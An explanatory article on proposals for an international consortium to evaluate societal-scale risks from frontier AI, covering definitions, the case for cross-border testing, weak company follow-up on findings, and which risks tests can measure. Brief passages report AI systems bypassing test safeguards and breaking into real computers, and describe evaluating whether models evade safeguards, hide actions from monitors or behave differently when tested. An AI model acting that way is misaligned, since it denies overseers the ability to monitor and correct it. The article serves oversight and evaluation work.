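# International consortia for evaluating societal-scale risks from advanced AI

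## What an international evaluation consortium is

An international evaluation consortium is a proposed body through which AI developers, independent testers and governments would jointly assess whether the most capable AI systems could harm whole societies. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the proposal in detail and gives the consortium three objectives. It would act as a go-between for developers, testers, regulators and others such as academics, including when a test reveals something dangerous. It would write testing standards and bring them into use quickly, with little bureaucracy. It would also advise regulators on building their own capacity to assess risk and on checking that testers are competent.

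Parts of such a consortium already exist. Developers test their own models, private organisations test them by arrangement with the developers, and several governments run testing institutes that compare methods with one another. A consortium would add common rules about who tests which model, what standard the tests must meet, and what participants do with the results.

### Basic terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Because the frontier moves, a fixed list of models cannot define a consortium's remit. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 were frontier models in 2023, but newer models have long since surpassed them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add to the definition that a frontier system's capabilities may be dangerous enough to pose significant risks to society. A model keeps any such capabilities after it falls behind the frontier,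 so their scheme continues to test it rigorously.

An *evaluation* is an empirical assessment of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or could cause, including tests of its safeguards. AI researchers long relied on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that yield a score. Gruetzemacher and colleagues review why a benchmark score is a poor guide to danger. An average over many questions gives little idea of how a model would behave in a particular situation, and a developer can tune a model to the benchmark without improving the ability the benchmark was meant to measure. Newer work treats a capability as a hidden trait that explains a system's performance and predicts its behaviour outside the test. Evaluators also use red teaming, in which people try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model.

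Engineers traditionally use the word *testing* more narrowly, to mean checking a product against its specification (verification) and its intended purpose (validation). A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so an evaluator must first decide which harms to look for. A consortium would have to settle this, among other things.

An *audit* is broader than an evaluation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, drawing on work by Mökander and others, separate three kinds: technical audits of the AI system, governance audits of the developer's policies and decisions, and audits of the applications built on the model. Evaluations are part of technical audits. For example, testing whether a model can break into a power company's network is an evaluation, while checking whether the developer's board looked at the result before release is part of a governance audit.

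*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to an internal safety team, minimum internal standards for technical controls and a board committee to review compliance, which are largely matters of governance. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Hiring an auditor does not by itself settle whether an outsider will test a model, or which model.

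Some arrangements combine the two kinds of work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a plan for evaluators from the consultancy Accenture to red-team models and test safeguards. Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's, and can also verify that it is keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should be able to see or how they should report.

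A *third-party evaluator* is an organisation that tests a model it neither built nor owns. Such an evaluator may still not be independent, because the developer may also be its main customer. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets a stricter test. Under that test, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it. The evaluator should also keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on its findings.

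Few organisations did this work when the consortium was proposed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed six known third-party evaluators as of September 2023, in a non-exhaustive table. They credited only the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, with a strong record of objective research, and wrote that the others doing frontier risk evaluations had strong ties to the laboratories whose systems they tested. A consortium would not remove those ties on its own, because the developers would be members.

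A *national evaluator* is a government body that tests AI systems, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These bodies do not build or own the models they test, but each answers to a government that may have its own reasons to share or withhold results.

A *consortium* is a standing association of separate organisations, possibly of different kinds, that pool work and agree on rules for a shared purpose. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emphasise that a consortium can do things its members would find difficult or impossible alone, partly because they share resources and knowledge, and partly because formal membership lends credibility. Its legal form can vary. It could be a private association of companies and testers, or it could have states as members.

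### Societal-scale risk

The definition of *societal-scale risk* determines what a consortium would look for. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of AI risks organised by who is accountable for them, distinguishes harm to individuals from harm on the scale of an entire society, but also counts harm to individuals and groups as societal-scale once it is widespread enough.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues based their definition on that one. It covers risks that AI poses to large social systems, such as global supply chains, finance or geopolitical stability. It also covers risks to nations or other large groups, if bad outcomes such as war, human rights violations or economic harm are widespread enough.

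The "flash crash" of 2010 meets the definition. According to Critch and Russell, stock-trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People then intervened and reversed the damage. No single firm had caused the crash, and it harmed the financial system as a whole.

Trading algorithms would fall outside the consortium's remit because they are narrow systems built for one task. The consortium Gruetzemacher and colleagues propose would deal with societal-scale risks from frontier systems. They hold that narrow AI that threatens society still needs evaluating, but as a separate layer of work.

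Their main example of a risk that is not societal-scale is autonomous vehicles. A malfunctioning car can kill people, but they argue that in the worst case it poses about the same risk as a human driver, and that the harm does not spread widely enough. This argument works best if cars fail one at a time. A flaw in software shared by a whole fleet, or an attack on it, could disable many vehicles at once, which would be harder to classify. They similarly argue that if one AI system controlling industrial machinery failed, other users would stop using it before the danger spread. That assumes users have time to react, but in the flash crash they had minutes.

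"Sufficiently widespread" has no numerical threshold. By contrast, Shevlane and colleagues, in 2023 work on evaluating models for extreme risks which the consortium proposal cites, count a risk as extreme if it involves tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable disruption of the social and political order. Societal-scale risk is a wider category that also includes harms AI already causes and slow changes, such as the effects of automation on work or a general decline in people's thinking skills. This breadth makes evaluation harder, because a test for help with weapons design can produce results in weeks, but nobody has a comparable test for a slow change in how people think.

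### Four jobs for an international body

Proposals for international AI institutions often run together jobs that call for different staff and different powers.

One job is to summarise the science. A body that does this gathers existing research and states what experts know, but it tests nothing itself and so depends on other people's measurements. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does this job. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel advised countries in its second thematic brief, issued on 22 November 2026, that they could adapt openly available models or build narrower systems of their own.

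The body can produce those measurements by having its own testers run the tests or, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest, by assigning the work to outside evaluators whose competence it has checked. Either way, it needs access to particular models, often before release, which raises concerns about commercial secrecy and national security.

Setting standards means agreeing how evaluators should carry out a test, how they should report it, and what result should count as a warning. Both companies and governments can do this. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports on a plan by the three companies for a body modelled on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. FINRA also disciplines its member firms, so a close copy would do more than set standards.

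Enforcement is the power to make a developer comply, for instance by blocking a release or imposing a fine. States hold most of this power, and they can also make access to their markets conditional on compliance. In a video message to a UN summit in November 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept common safety principles before they can sell in a market, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

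An evaluation consortium tests advanced AI systems and sets standards. Scientific panels would draw on its results, and its work is also tied to enforcement, because a finding of danger is of little use unless someone can act on it. Distinguishing these roles makes it easier to see what states might agree to, because a government that would never let a foreign body halt a model might still accept that body's measurements.

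### From the 2023 proposal to the end of 2026

Gruetzemacher and colleagues ended their 2023 paper with a plan to consult the parties concerned, hold workshops, write a final proposal, raise money and create the consortium. Governments instead linked their own institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* dates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to November 2024 and lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Network met in Seoul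 in July 2026 and completed its first best-practice document, which guides third-party evaluators on matters such as choosing benchmarks and making results comparable. Neither government text gives the Network power to assign a model to a tester or to act on a dangerous result.

Calls for something stronger came in the autumn of 2026, after AI systems had bypassed test safeguards and broken into real computer systems. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland, leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" for standards and verification. On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies committed to a common evaluation framework in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch government, but founded no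 new organisation to run it. Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to begin discussing a framework that would include common approaches to testing and independent evaluation. He wanted them to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

As of early December 2026, no known international body has all the functions that the 2023 proposal describes. NAAIMES comes closest in method. The World AI Cooperation Organisation has support from more countries. Its founding agreement was signed on 16 July 2026 by 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). China describes the organisation's purpose as promoting cooperation and global governance in AI, which is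 much broader than testing frontier models.

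## Why evaluate across borders: the argument and its critics

Several arguments support evaluating frontier AI across borders. Harm crosses borders, so each country on its own spends too little on testing. Developers can seek out lenient testers or countries. Testers concentrate on the same popular tests, neglect other risks, and often don't share what they learn. Small states cannot test frontier models at all. Gruetzemacher and colleagues made most of these arguments in 2023, and much more evidence has since emerged for some than for others.

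### Harm that crosses borders

A country that pays for testing bears the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit, because a safer model is safer everywhere. Suppose a test programme costs $20 million and lowers the expected harm to the world (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) by $100 million. The programme is worth buying for the world as a whole, but a country that would suffer 10% of the harm gains only $10 million from it, so it will not pay $20 million alone. If ten such countries split the bill, each pays $2 million and still gains $10 million.

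Each of the ten countries would do even better if the other nine paid. The nine would then owe about $2.2 million each, which is still a good deal for them, and the tenth would gain $10 million without paying. If every country leaves the others to pay, the programme never starts. The ten therefore need an agreement under which each pays only if the others do, or a benefit they can withhold from countries that don't pay, such as a say in which tests come first.

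A country that would suffer 25% of the harm, by contrast, would gain $25 million, so it would pay the $20 million by itself, and the rest of the world would get the other $75 million in benefits free. But it would stop too early. If a second programme cost another $20 million and lowered world harm by a further $60 million, the country would gain only $15 million and would not fund it.

Britain resembles the larger country in the example. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of testing that the institute began in November 2023. Governments that contributed nothing can read it, so some international benefit arises without a consortium. This does not show whether Britain tests as much as the world would want, and Britain may have motives the example leaves out, such as influencing other countries' rules.

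Gruetzemacher and colleagues also compare shared AI evaluation with organic food labelling. A country can keep out falsely labelled produce even if its neighbours let it in, but a country outside an AI agreement can endanger the countries inside it. Shared evaluation therefore needs far more participants than a food label does, which makes it both more valuable and harder to achieve.

### Whether companies act on findings

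The $100 million in the example depends on someone acting on what the testers find. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, examines how often this happens. It covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identifies 1,120 distinct findings in them. It classes 211 of these as adverse, meaning that a test of an identifiable model or developer found a possible safety hazard of a kind covered by developers' own safety frameworks.

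The researchers then checked whether companies had responded publicly. They counted a response only if the company had publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly attributed it. Of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no such specific and proportionate response. They found documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and binding action in only one case.

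This method misses fixes that companies made quietly or announced without saying what prompted them. Companies can have good reasons for silence, since describing a fix may help attackers find the flaw. The sample also includes only published reports, so it may leave out problems that testers raised privately and developers fixed before release. The 86% is therefore closer to an upper limit on inaction than to an estimate of it. However, a documented fix may not have worked, or the company may have planned it anyway.

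Even so, the result matters for the underinvestment argument, because weak follow-up makes it harder to justify paying for tests, especially alone. Suppose every finding in the $20 million programme is worth the same and companies act on only 14% of them, the documented rate. The benefit to the world then falls from $100 million to $14 million, less than the programme costs. Ten countries sharing the bill break even if companies act on 20% of findings, while the country that bears 25% of the harm needs them to act on 80% if it pays alone. Nobody knows the true rate. The Belfer researchers compared AI testing with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal mechanisms for response and follow-up could make companies more consistent.

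### Shopping for a lenient tester

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe how a race to the bottom could begin. Suppose the law requires an accredited evaluator to approve a model before release and lets the developer choose which one. A strict evaluator takes longer and finds more problems, but its approval is worth no more to the developer than a lenient one's, so lenient evaluators win the business.

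Two slower effects then make the problem harder to reverse. Evaluators who report few faults see little need to invest in better methods, so they become less able to find any. People also get used to clean results, which makes bad ones more awkward to report. Some evaluators may highlight trivial faults to look thorough.

Countries can compete in the same way. A government with loose rules may attract AI companies and keep much of the economic gain, while any global harm falls mostly on other countries. Without an agreed standard, it can also defend its rules by pointing to the least demanding evaluator it can find.

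So far there is better evidence for the conditions that would allow such a race than for the race itself. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who runs the tests, who pays and what becomes public. But where outside testing is voluntary, a developer that dislikes a strict evaluator can decline to be tested. Shopping for a lenient evaluator becomes a more serious danger once the law requires a test, and such laws are new. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, but only from 2028. California's law of September 2026 lets organisations earn a state designation as independent verifiers but does not require developers to use one.

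Developers also face pressure toward stricter standards, because a developer that wants to sell in a large, strict market has to satisfy that market's rules wherever the developer is based. A consortium could stop developers from shopping between testers by choosing the tester itself, but it could stop them from shopping between countries only if the important markets joined.

### Popular tests and neglected risks

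Of the six evaluators that Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed in 2023, three worked on deception by AI systems, only one worked on biological risks, and none listed the concentration of economic or political power. Six organisations are too few to prove much, but the concern is that evaluators will keep choosing risks on which they can make quick progress, because this brings recognition, and leave more speculative risks unexamined.

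Evaluators may also cluster around the same developers. METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, lists six evaluation reports from mid-April 2025 to September 2026. Five cover OpenAI or Anthropic models and came out of partnerships with those companies. The other covers the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR evaluated without their developers' involvement. Access probably explains much of this pattern, since evaluators can study a model most closely when its developer cooperates.

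*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks. Of 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The third-party share was small, and the same outside organisations appeared repeatedly across developers. Kalkar and colleagues note that plans for independent verification concentrate on catastrophic risks from the models themselves, with much less attention to harms that arise when a hospital or an employer uses a model.

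Repeating a test can be useful because testing methods are immature and a second team can catch the first team's mistakes. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want independent checks of this kind. Repetition is wasteful when five teams run the same test because none of them knows about the others. A coordinator could prevent that, but if it set everyone's priorities and overlooked a danger, every tester would overlook it too.

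### Findings that do not travel

In 2023 evaluators had no common forum, definitions or reporting standards. They learned about one another's results through personal contacts, academic papers and preprint searches. The Network's best-practice document of July 2026 fills a small part of this gap.

Many test results never become public. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the US research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could find published safety results for only 31 of them, nine of which had results at or before launch. The companies may have tested more models privately, but a tester in another country would have to repeat that work. The gap extends beyond China. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety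 disclosures, study finds* describes an index of 30 AI agents, of which 25 had no published internal safety results and 23 had no published data from third-party testing.

Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they worried about trade secrets, according to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. As a compromise, a consortium could circulate sensitive findings among its members. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compare this with the way security researchers share newly discovered software flaws. But *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) describes the reporting of flaws in general-purpose AI as far behind that in software security, and proposes standardised flaw reports.

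However, Kalkar and colleagues argue that a result holds only for the system version, use and setting that the evaluator examined, and that nobody should automatically apply it in another jurisdiction. A model that refuses dangerous requests in English may not refuse them in another language. The argument for sharing methods, raw results and warnings is therefore stronger than the argument for sharing verdicts that a system is acceptable.

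### States without testers of their own

A country that would suffer 1% of the harm in the earlier example would gain $1 million from a $20 million programme. It would not pay for the programme alone, but its proportional share of a joint one would be only $200,000. Specialists are also scarce, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues expect that even an international consortium might struggle to match the salaries AI developers offer. A developer has little commercial reason to give a small market early access to a model.

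Such a country could save even the $200,000 by reading what larger countries publish, but it would then depend on their choice of tests. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) points out that every evaluation reflects a judgement about which harms matter, and that evaluators can miss harms to communities they have overlooked, for example when English-speaking and Western perspectives dominate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a study of 213 national AI strategy documents from 54 countries, which found that countries varied widely in which safety measures they considered important.

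Small states therefore have reason to want a say in what a consortium tests, as well as copies of its reports. They do not each need a laboratory that can test every frontier model.

### One hub or many links

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also argue that a consortium would simplify communication. If eight developers, ten evaluators and twelve governments each had to deal with every member of the other two groups, there would be 296 links: 80 between developers and evaluators (8 × 10), 96 between developers and governments (8 × 12) and 120 between evaluators and governments (10 × 12). If all 30 organisations dealt with a central hub instead, there would be 30 links. The gap would widen as more organisations joined, because a ninth developer would add 22 links without the hub and one with it.

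This count overstates the saving. Many of the 296 links would never be used, since a government with no AI industry may not need to talk to each of ten evaluators. The count also treats all links as equal, although agreeing on secure access to an unreleased model takes far more work than exchanging published reports. A hub would not remove that work, because the evaluator and the developer would still have to arrange the test.

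A hub also adds delay. A message that could go straight from an evaluator to a government passes through an intermediary, whose staff may need to check it or ask permission to forward it. The delay hardly matters for an annual report, but could matter a great deal if a model is about to be released. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the extra layer might make coordination harder.

Finally, a hub is a single point of failure. If attackers break into it, or its largest funder leaves, all 30 organisations are affected at once, whereas a broken direct link leaves the other 295 working. The hub may also fail gradually. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite research on "zombie" international organisations, which continue to exist but make no real progress, often because their best staff have left or member states have politicised them. Direct emergency lines would reduce the danger, and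 if each of the eight developers kept one to its home government, the total would rise only from 30 links to 38.

### Developers know their systems best

Some critics object to any outside testing, national or international, because developers built the systems, have the staff and computers to test them, and can see internal details that outsiders cannot. Gruetzemacher and colleagues attribute a strong version of this view to Google DeepMind, citing Weidinger and colleagues as saying that developers should test capabilities with minimal outside involvement.

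Weidinger and colleagues take a milder position. They divide evaluation into three layers: what a system can do, how people interact with it, and how it affects society. They give primary responsibility for the first layer to developers, for the second to companies that build applications, and for much of the third to governments and other third parties. But they also see good reasons for independent auditors to test capabilities. When a test is meant to assure others that a system is safe, they want the system's evaluators to be meaningfully separate from its developers, because developers who know the test can end up optimising for it.

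There is some evidence that developers report their own results honestly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared developers' published scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with its own runs for models released between 2023 and 2025. Most matched closely, but Epoch could rerun that test, so a developer that exaggerated would risk exposure. Outsiders cannot easily repeat a confidential test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, so a developer has more room to be optimistic about the results.

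Developers now rarely argue that they should be the only ones to test their models. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry association, describes third-party assessment as a way to confirm safety claims and add independence and expertise. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls the role of independent evaluations critical. The objection is more convincing when outside evaluators have limited access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that third-party evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces, which gives them little view of risks inside the company. Such evaluators will know less than the developer, but that is a reason to give them more access. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that states already let international inspectors into nuclear facilities.

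### Governments should test in-house

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) gives three reasons for governments to build their own monitoring capacity. The results would fit policymakers' needs more closely, because the same institution would set the questions and use the answers. Officials would gain technical skills that other parts of government could draw on. Governments could reuse the infrastructure for new purposes and depend less on outsiders.

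Whittlestone and Clark expected a hybrid in which governments set the direction and share the work with third parties, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite their paper as a case against third-party testing. Whittlestone and Clark also imagined governments examining commercially available systems with no more access than an ordinary customer has, whereas a consortium would often need to examine frontier models before release.

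In-house testing can also lack independence or openness. Officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a division of the US Commerce Department, were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes a federal framework for deciding which frontier models companies can release. The government disclosed 132 pages of records about it after a lawsuit, but Marcus says they revealed very little. Other countries would find it hard to rely on results from such a process. Whittlestone and Clark's reasons for public expertise still hold, however, and a government with its own skilled testers would be better able to judge a consortium's work.

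### A national consortium would be easier to build

Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that a national consortium would be simpler to set up and expand, more flexible, and better able to enforce its decisions. It would work within only one legal system and need only one government's support, and it could avoid the problem of a major power refusing to take part. They suggest that several national consortia might later coordinate.

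This is a good argument for starting with national bodies, particularly in a country large enough to pay for its own tests, but a weaker one for stopping there. A national body has little reason to count harm abroad, and it does nothing for states that cannot build one. Agreement can also be hard within one country. Besides the Illinois and California laws, Connecticut has a pilot programme that can select up to five verification organisations, Virginia is studying whether such organisations would be feasible, and a bill in Congress would require assessments every six months. If national bodies each develop their own methods first, they will have more to undo when they try to compare results.

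### Testing may lend false reassurance

Evaluators warn that a model that passes a test is not necessarily safe, though the public may assume it is. The UK AI Security Institute considers the science too immature for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. Weidinger and colleagues explain that even careful tests miss things because evaluators choose a few harms from many, cannot test for failures nobody has imagined, and struggle to measure harms that develop slowly.

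Testing could backfire by making people trust models too much. Suppose ten of every hundred models are dangerous, and a test catches six of them. If developers withhold those six, four dangerous models reach the public instead of ten. But if people then use tested models two and a half times as widely, those four can do as much harm as all ten would have done.

The final product may also differ from the one that outsiders tested. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards, but the UK institute could not properly test whether the final configuration worked, so the public had only OpenAI's word that it did.

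The online essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* goes further, objecting that evaluation regimes let companies continue until an outsider shows that a system is dangerous, when companies should have to show that it is safe. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* is less hostile to testing, but warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

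A consortium could reduce these dangers by publishing what its evaluators did not test, withdrawing a result when the model changes, and refusing to issue a general certificate of safety. The burden of proof is a separate matter, because a regulator can use the same test under two different rules. It can allow release unless the test reveals danger, or forbid release until the developer has made a convincing case for safety, with the test as part of the evidence. The second rule requires much stronger tests, and for some risks no existing test is strong enough.

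## Which risks it would measure

A consortium would need a list of risks to test for. The usual candidates are biological and chemical misuse, cyberattack, loss of control, AI that speeds up AI research, manipulation, concentration of power, and economic disruption. Tests can show much more about some of these risks than others. For example, an evaluator can watch a model break into a computer but can't observe mass job losses in a laboratory.

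### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* describes three layers that help explain the difference. At the capability layer, evaluators study the system by itself, including its outputs, training data and filters. At the human interaction layer, they study what people do with the system and how it affects them, which always requires human participants. At the systemic impact layer, they study effects on the economy, public institutions or the environment, some of which appear only once very many people use the system.

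Weidinger and colleagues apply all three layers to dangerous biological information. At the capability layer, evaluators check whether a model can produce such information. At the human interaction layer, they might study how likely people are to follow dangerous instructions by accident while using the model as a laboratory assistant, or how many obstacles a malicious user faces. At the systemic layer, they might model how a new biological hazard would spread. A bad result at one layer need not mean much harm overall, because accurate instructions do little damage if nobody who wants them can carry them out.

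Most testing happens at the capability layer. Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations known to them in October 2023 and found that few covered the other two layers. They attributed this partly to the reports that developers publish with major new models, which mostly contain capability tests. An evaluator can also rerun an automated test on every new model, whereas a study with volunteers costs more and takes much longer, and systemic effects may not exist until after release.

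Developers in a hurry also reuse old tests. In 2019, researchers introduced a test for bias in the sentiment of a model's text, which the developers of GPT-3 and then Gopher adapted. The developers of PaLM 2 later used Gopher's prompts to measure toxic output in several languages instead. Reuse saves time and makes models easier to compare, but an early choice about what to measure can last for years.

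### From capability to harm

Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out a biological attack, and 1% of them, or ten people, each make one attempt every year. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.01 a year, or one per century. If an AI model raises the chance to 0.5%, the expected number rises to 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. The chance of at least one success within a decade rises from about 10% to about 39%.

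Evaluators test parts of an attack because they cannot measure a 0.1% chance of success directly, which would take thousands of volunteers attempting a real attack. Suppose an attack has three steps and an attacker succeeds at each 10% of the time. The attacker then completes all three 0.1% of the time (10% × 10% × 10%). If the model raises the success rate of one step to 50%, the rate for the whole attack rises to 0.5%. Evaluators could measure the change in that step by giving some volunteers the model and others only a search engine, and asking both groups to do a harmless version of the step. They would still have to assume that the harmless version is as hard as the dangerous one, and that the model does not help with the other two steps.

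A model test helps estimate only the rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. The number of potential attackers and the share who try have to come from intelligence agencies and social research, and errors in those numbers can matter more than errors in the test. With 10,000 potential attackers instead of 1,000, the expected number of successes with AI help would be 0.5 a year, and with 100 it would be 0.005. The model may also change how many people try. If an attack started to look easier and 2% of the original 1,000 tried each year, the expected number would double to 0.1.

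The calculation also counts successful attacks, not deaths. If a successful attack kills 10,000 people on average, expected deaths rise from 100 to 500 a year, but the average death toll per attack depends on hospitals, medicines and how quickly doctors notice the outbreak.

This suggests that a consortium and governments could divide the work. The consortium could report, for example, that a model makes one step of an attack five times as likely to succeed. Each government could then combine that figure with its own secret estimates of who might attack, without having to share them.

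### What tests can show in each domain

For biological and chemical weapons, evaluators can observe whether a model answers expert questions correctly, spots mistakes in a laboratory plan and refuses dangerous requests. They can also measure how much it helps beginners by testing it with volunteers. But they must infer whether a real attacker could get the materials and equipment, has enough practical skill and would escape detection.

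Cyberattack is easier to test, because a model either gets into a system or does not. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes cybersecurity tasks that a computer can score. In 2026, AI systems broke into real computers, which removed some of the doubt about whether these skills work outside a laboratory. The damage is harder to predict, because it depends on how quickly organisations repair their software and whether defenders use similar models to find the flaws first.

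Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Evaluators can observe whether a model can work unaided for a long time, get around safeguards or hide its actions from a monitoring system. They must infer whether it would try to do these things in ordinary use, which is harder if models behave differently when tested. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes separate lines of work on capabilities that could lead to loss of control and on how well automated monitoring catches bad behaviour. Both are needed because a capable model under good monitoring may be safer than a weaker one that nobody monitors.

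AI that speeds up AI research could leave people less time to find and fix other dangers. Evaluators can test this ability by giving models research tasks, and the results so far are uneven. In November 2026, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models are much stronger at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

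Whether AI speeds up a whole company is a separate question that requires evidence from inside the company. METR studied this at Anthropic in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore cannot properly check the estimate.

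Manipulation would be evaluated mainly at the human interaction layer. Researchers can let people talk to a model and measure whether their beliefs change, but they must infer whether the change lasts, whether it affects how people vote or spend money, and how many people a campaign would reach. Weidinger and colleagues cite research in which people believed false content more readily in video than in text, yet their 2023 survey found no evaluations of AI-generated video.

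Concentration of power depends much more on who controls a model than on the model itself. An evaluator could check whether a model refuses to help an official escape legal limits, but a company or government can also gain power by using a well-behaved model that nobody else has. Evaluators would learn more from tracking who owns the computing power, who can use unreleased models and who receives the profits. They would have to use judgement to estimate how far these advantages turn into political control.

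For economic disruption, evaluators can observe which work tasks a model performs well, but they must infer how quickly employers will adopt it, whether employers will cut staff or produce more, and what new jobs will appear. METR warns that a model's ability to do eight-hour software tasks does not mean it can automate all jobs, since most jobs involve other people and goals that no computer can score. Employment statistics and company surveys are better evidence, but they become available after the change has begun.

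### How quickly models outgrow tests

METR's work on time horizons shows how quickly a test can stop being useful. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. This measures the difficulty of the tasks the model can do, not how long it works, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

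In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, METR 2026). The larger set was adequate for only a short time. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). The best model at the time of the forecast, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. In February its successor, Opus 4.6, reached an estimated 12 hours and solved 14 of the 19 longest software engineering tasks at least some of the time.

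METR had so few difficult tasks left that it could no longer measure Opus 4.6 precisely. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

In November METR added tasks that should take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America. At that rate, a set of tasks that can measure horizons up to four times as long as today's best would be enough for about eight months. If an international body took a year to agree on such a test, the best models would be beyond its range before anyone used it. Members would do better to agree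 on a procedure for replacing tests than to negotiate each test.

Replacing the tasks also gets more expensive. If a new set has 50 tasks of 100 hours each, and three professionals attempt each task at $100 an hour, the human comparison alone would cost $1.5 million.

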